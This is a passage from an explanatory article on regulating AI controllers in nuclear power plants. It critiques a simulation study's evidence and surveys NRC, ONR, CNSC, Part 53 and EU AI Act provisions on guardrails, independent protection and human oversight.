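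The frequency results are also hard to interpret. The simulated grid runs at 60 hertz, but Ibrahim and Lim list an under-frequency trip at 49 hertz, which looks like a value for a 50-hertz grid. They model the grid as so large that one plant cannot change its frequency, yet they report different frequencies for different controllers. In a supplementary check at full power, the median lowest frequency was 58.956 hertz with the AI and 58.949 hertz with each of the other two controllers. They also report "uniform pass/fail outcomes" across the three controllers in that check, which is difficult to reconcile with the failures in the main tests.

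Ibrahim and Lim based their licensing conclusions on one run per scenario because they believe regulators want deterministic evidence instead of statistics. A deterministic test gives the same answer when repeated, but that does not show that the scenarios represent what a plant will face. Even if the eight scenarios were a random sample, eight passes could not rule out a failure rate of 31 percent. The AI had also trained on most of the same kinds of scenario, with the combined one kept for the final test.

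They plan to restore the missing reactivity effects, connect real control hardware and add a Simplex-style supervisor. These changes would help, but with any simulator the owner also needs plant measurements to show that it matches the plant, and a separate hazard analysis to show that its list of scenarios is complete.

### What regulators have published

The three regulators' paper sorts AI systems by their autonomy and by the consequences of failure. The most demanding group may include "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms", because people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. In that group, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures. The paper is explicitly neither requirements nor guidance, and approval in one country does not bind the others.

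The CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest choosing the simplest technology that will do the job and using conventional systems to limit what an AI can output. They also ask owners to look for indirect effects. In one example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often.

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment by the Southwest Research Institute of NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had potential gaps. Many of these guides assume that a person carries out a task, such as a periodic test. For AI in safety systems, the institute expected full testing before operation, including tests of software malfunctions and fail-safe design. It also wanted designs to recognise unfamiliar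 inputs and abnormal outputs, and to stop errors from spreading.

An NRC working group then considered nine ways to fill the gaps. The group preferred issuing staff guidance or a general AI guide over writing new rules or relying on existing AI standards, according to Dennis (2025) in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

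A mock application gives a better idea of what reviewers would ask. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, describe an exercise in which Argonne submitted its diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, as a monitor for a sodium purification system. Sandia National Laboratories developed the evaluation. A checklist first showed whether the application was ready for review, with four levels for matters such as performance, transparency and security. The reviewers then asked questions such as:

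- How did the developers separate training data from test data?
- How does accuracy change with each input, or when a faulty sensor is removed?
- What performance must the program reach before the owner installs it?
- How will the owner know when it needs recalibration?

Vilim and colleagues point out that the most accurate model may not produce the safest system. They think the required accuracy should be based on how accuracy affects safety, but leave that for future work. For an AI controller, this would mean using the margin to a limit to work out the largest forecast error the plant could tolerate.

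The NRC's later work has also concentrated on monitoring. In slides from May 2026, the NRC describes a graded approach in which the amount of scrutiny depends on the equipment's importance, the program's function, the consequences of failure and the maturity of the technology. In September 2026, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that the agency was preparing a new AI strategy. NRC officials described aims that mostly concerned the agency's own work, such as reducing paperwork for inspectors.

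Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name does not imply a more capable system.

The March 2026 report from Britain's ONR, written by the safety consultancy Adelard, discusses why AI is hard to assure. The problems include behaviour learned from data, unexpected outputs, and people's tendency to credit a program with understanding it lacks.

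International work is at an early stage. The three regulators list nuclear software standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), such as IEC 60880 for the most important safety functions, but these standards concern conventional software. The regulators treat them as a starting point and did not expect AI-specific nuclear standards soon. The IAEA's innovation network has a working group on AI. At the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators and plant owners worked through the case of an AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. According to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, they stressed keeping several layers of defence.

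### Part 53 and the EU AI Act

Part 53, the new US licensing framework for reactors of any type, took effect on 29 April 2026. Its most relevant passage for AI control concerns load following. Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may follow demand if at least one of these can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation:

- a protection system with more cautious setpoints than the safety analysis relies on;
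- an automated control system;
- a licensed operator.

A reference governor could fill the second role. But the passage does not mention AI or specify what evidence the automated system needs. It seems to allow a single AI controller both to follow demand and to be the only system that can refuse it. An owner should avoid that arrangement even if the rule permits it, since one mistaken forecast would defeat both functions.

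Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, meaning the mechanisms that directly affect reactivity or power. While the reactor contains fuel, only a suitably licensed operator may approve an emergency departure from the technical specifications. An AI controller could recommend such a departure but not authorise it.

Part 53 also makes smaller crews easier to justify. The law firm Pillsbury notes that some operators can qualify on a reactor design and then work at any plant of that design, and that some tasks may be done remotely. The Breakthrough Institute, in its *Part 53*, welcomes this flexibility because staffing rules written for large plants can become a major cost for small or more autonomous ones. The details may change again, since POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal to amend Part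 53 and several older rules. A final version is due for review around the end of the year.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, though it does not name reactor controllers. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned guardrail in a nuclear plant would therefore probably be high-risk. An AI controller might be too, although an owner could argue that independent protection prevents its failures from endangering anyone. The requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, and Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Operators of an AI controller would at least need to see which limit it was approaching and how to take over.

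### Separate protection or credit for the AI

When rules separate control from protection, nobody has to estimate the AI's probability of failure, and the owner can still update the AI within the limits that the safety analysis assumes. The separation requires extra equipment, and the safety case cannot take credit for the AI noticing trouble early.

Ibrahim and Lim want the AI's own behaviour to count as licensing evidence. There are reasonable arguments for this. Many layers of conventional equipment might be too expensive for a small reactor with no staff on site, and a good controller could prevent disturbances that would otherwise lead to a trip. The three regulators also accept that conventional technology cannot always prevent the consequences of an AI failure, but they conclude that this would make some uses very hard to justify, at least until there are better ways to verify AI.

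A run of 29 simulated demands without a failure is a weak basis for even a small amount of credit. It would support a failure rate below 1 in 10, the figure in the earlier example of an AI that can add trips, but the simulated demands are unlikely to represent the rare events that matter. The tenfold benefit in that example also depended on independent failures. The plant's trip record would be a safer basis for credit. If an AI controller halved the number of trips over many years without relaxing any limit, the owner could reasonably use the lower trip rate in a risk estimate and keep the protection system unchanged.

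People also disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. Bye argues that safety requirements should stay the same whatever technology a system contains. In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, Stephen Saunders argues that the NRC was wrong to treat AI largely as another software component, because it learns, changes and fails differently. A regulator can combine the two positions by demanding the same failure rate from every system but different evidence from one that learns.

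Saunders also worries that the NRC may lack the staff to judge such evidence. The US administration, which calls the agency "outdated and overly risk-averse", has proposed cutting its 2027 budget by about 8 percent and removing nearly 200 jobs. A smaller staff would strengthen the practical case for simple guardrails, because a reviewer can check a short program and its proof far more easily than a neural network that changes every few months.
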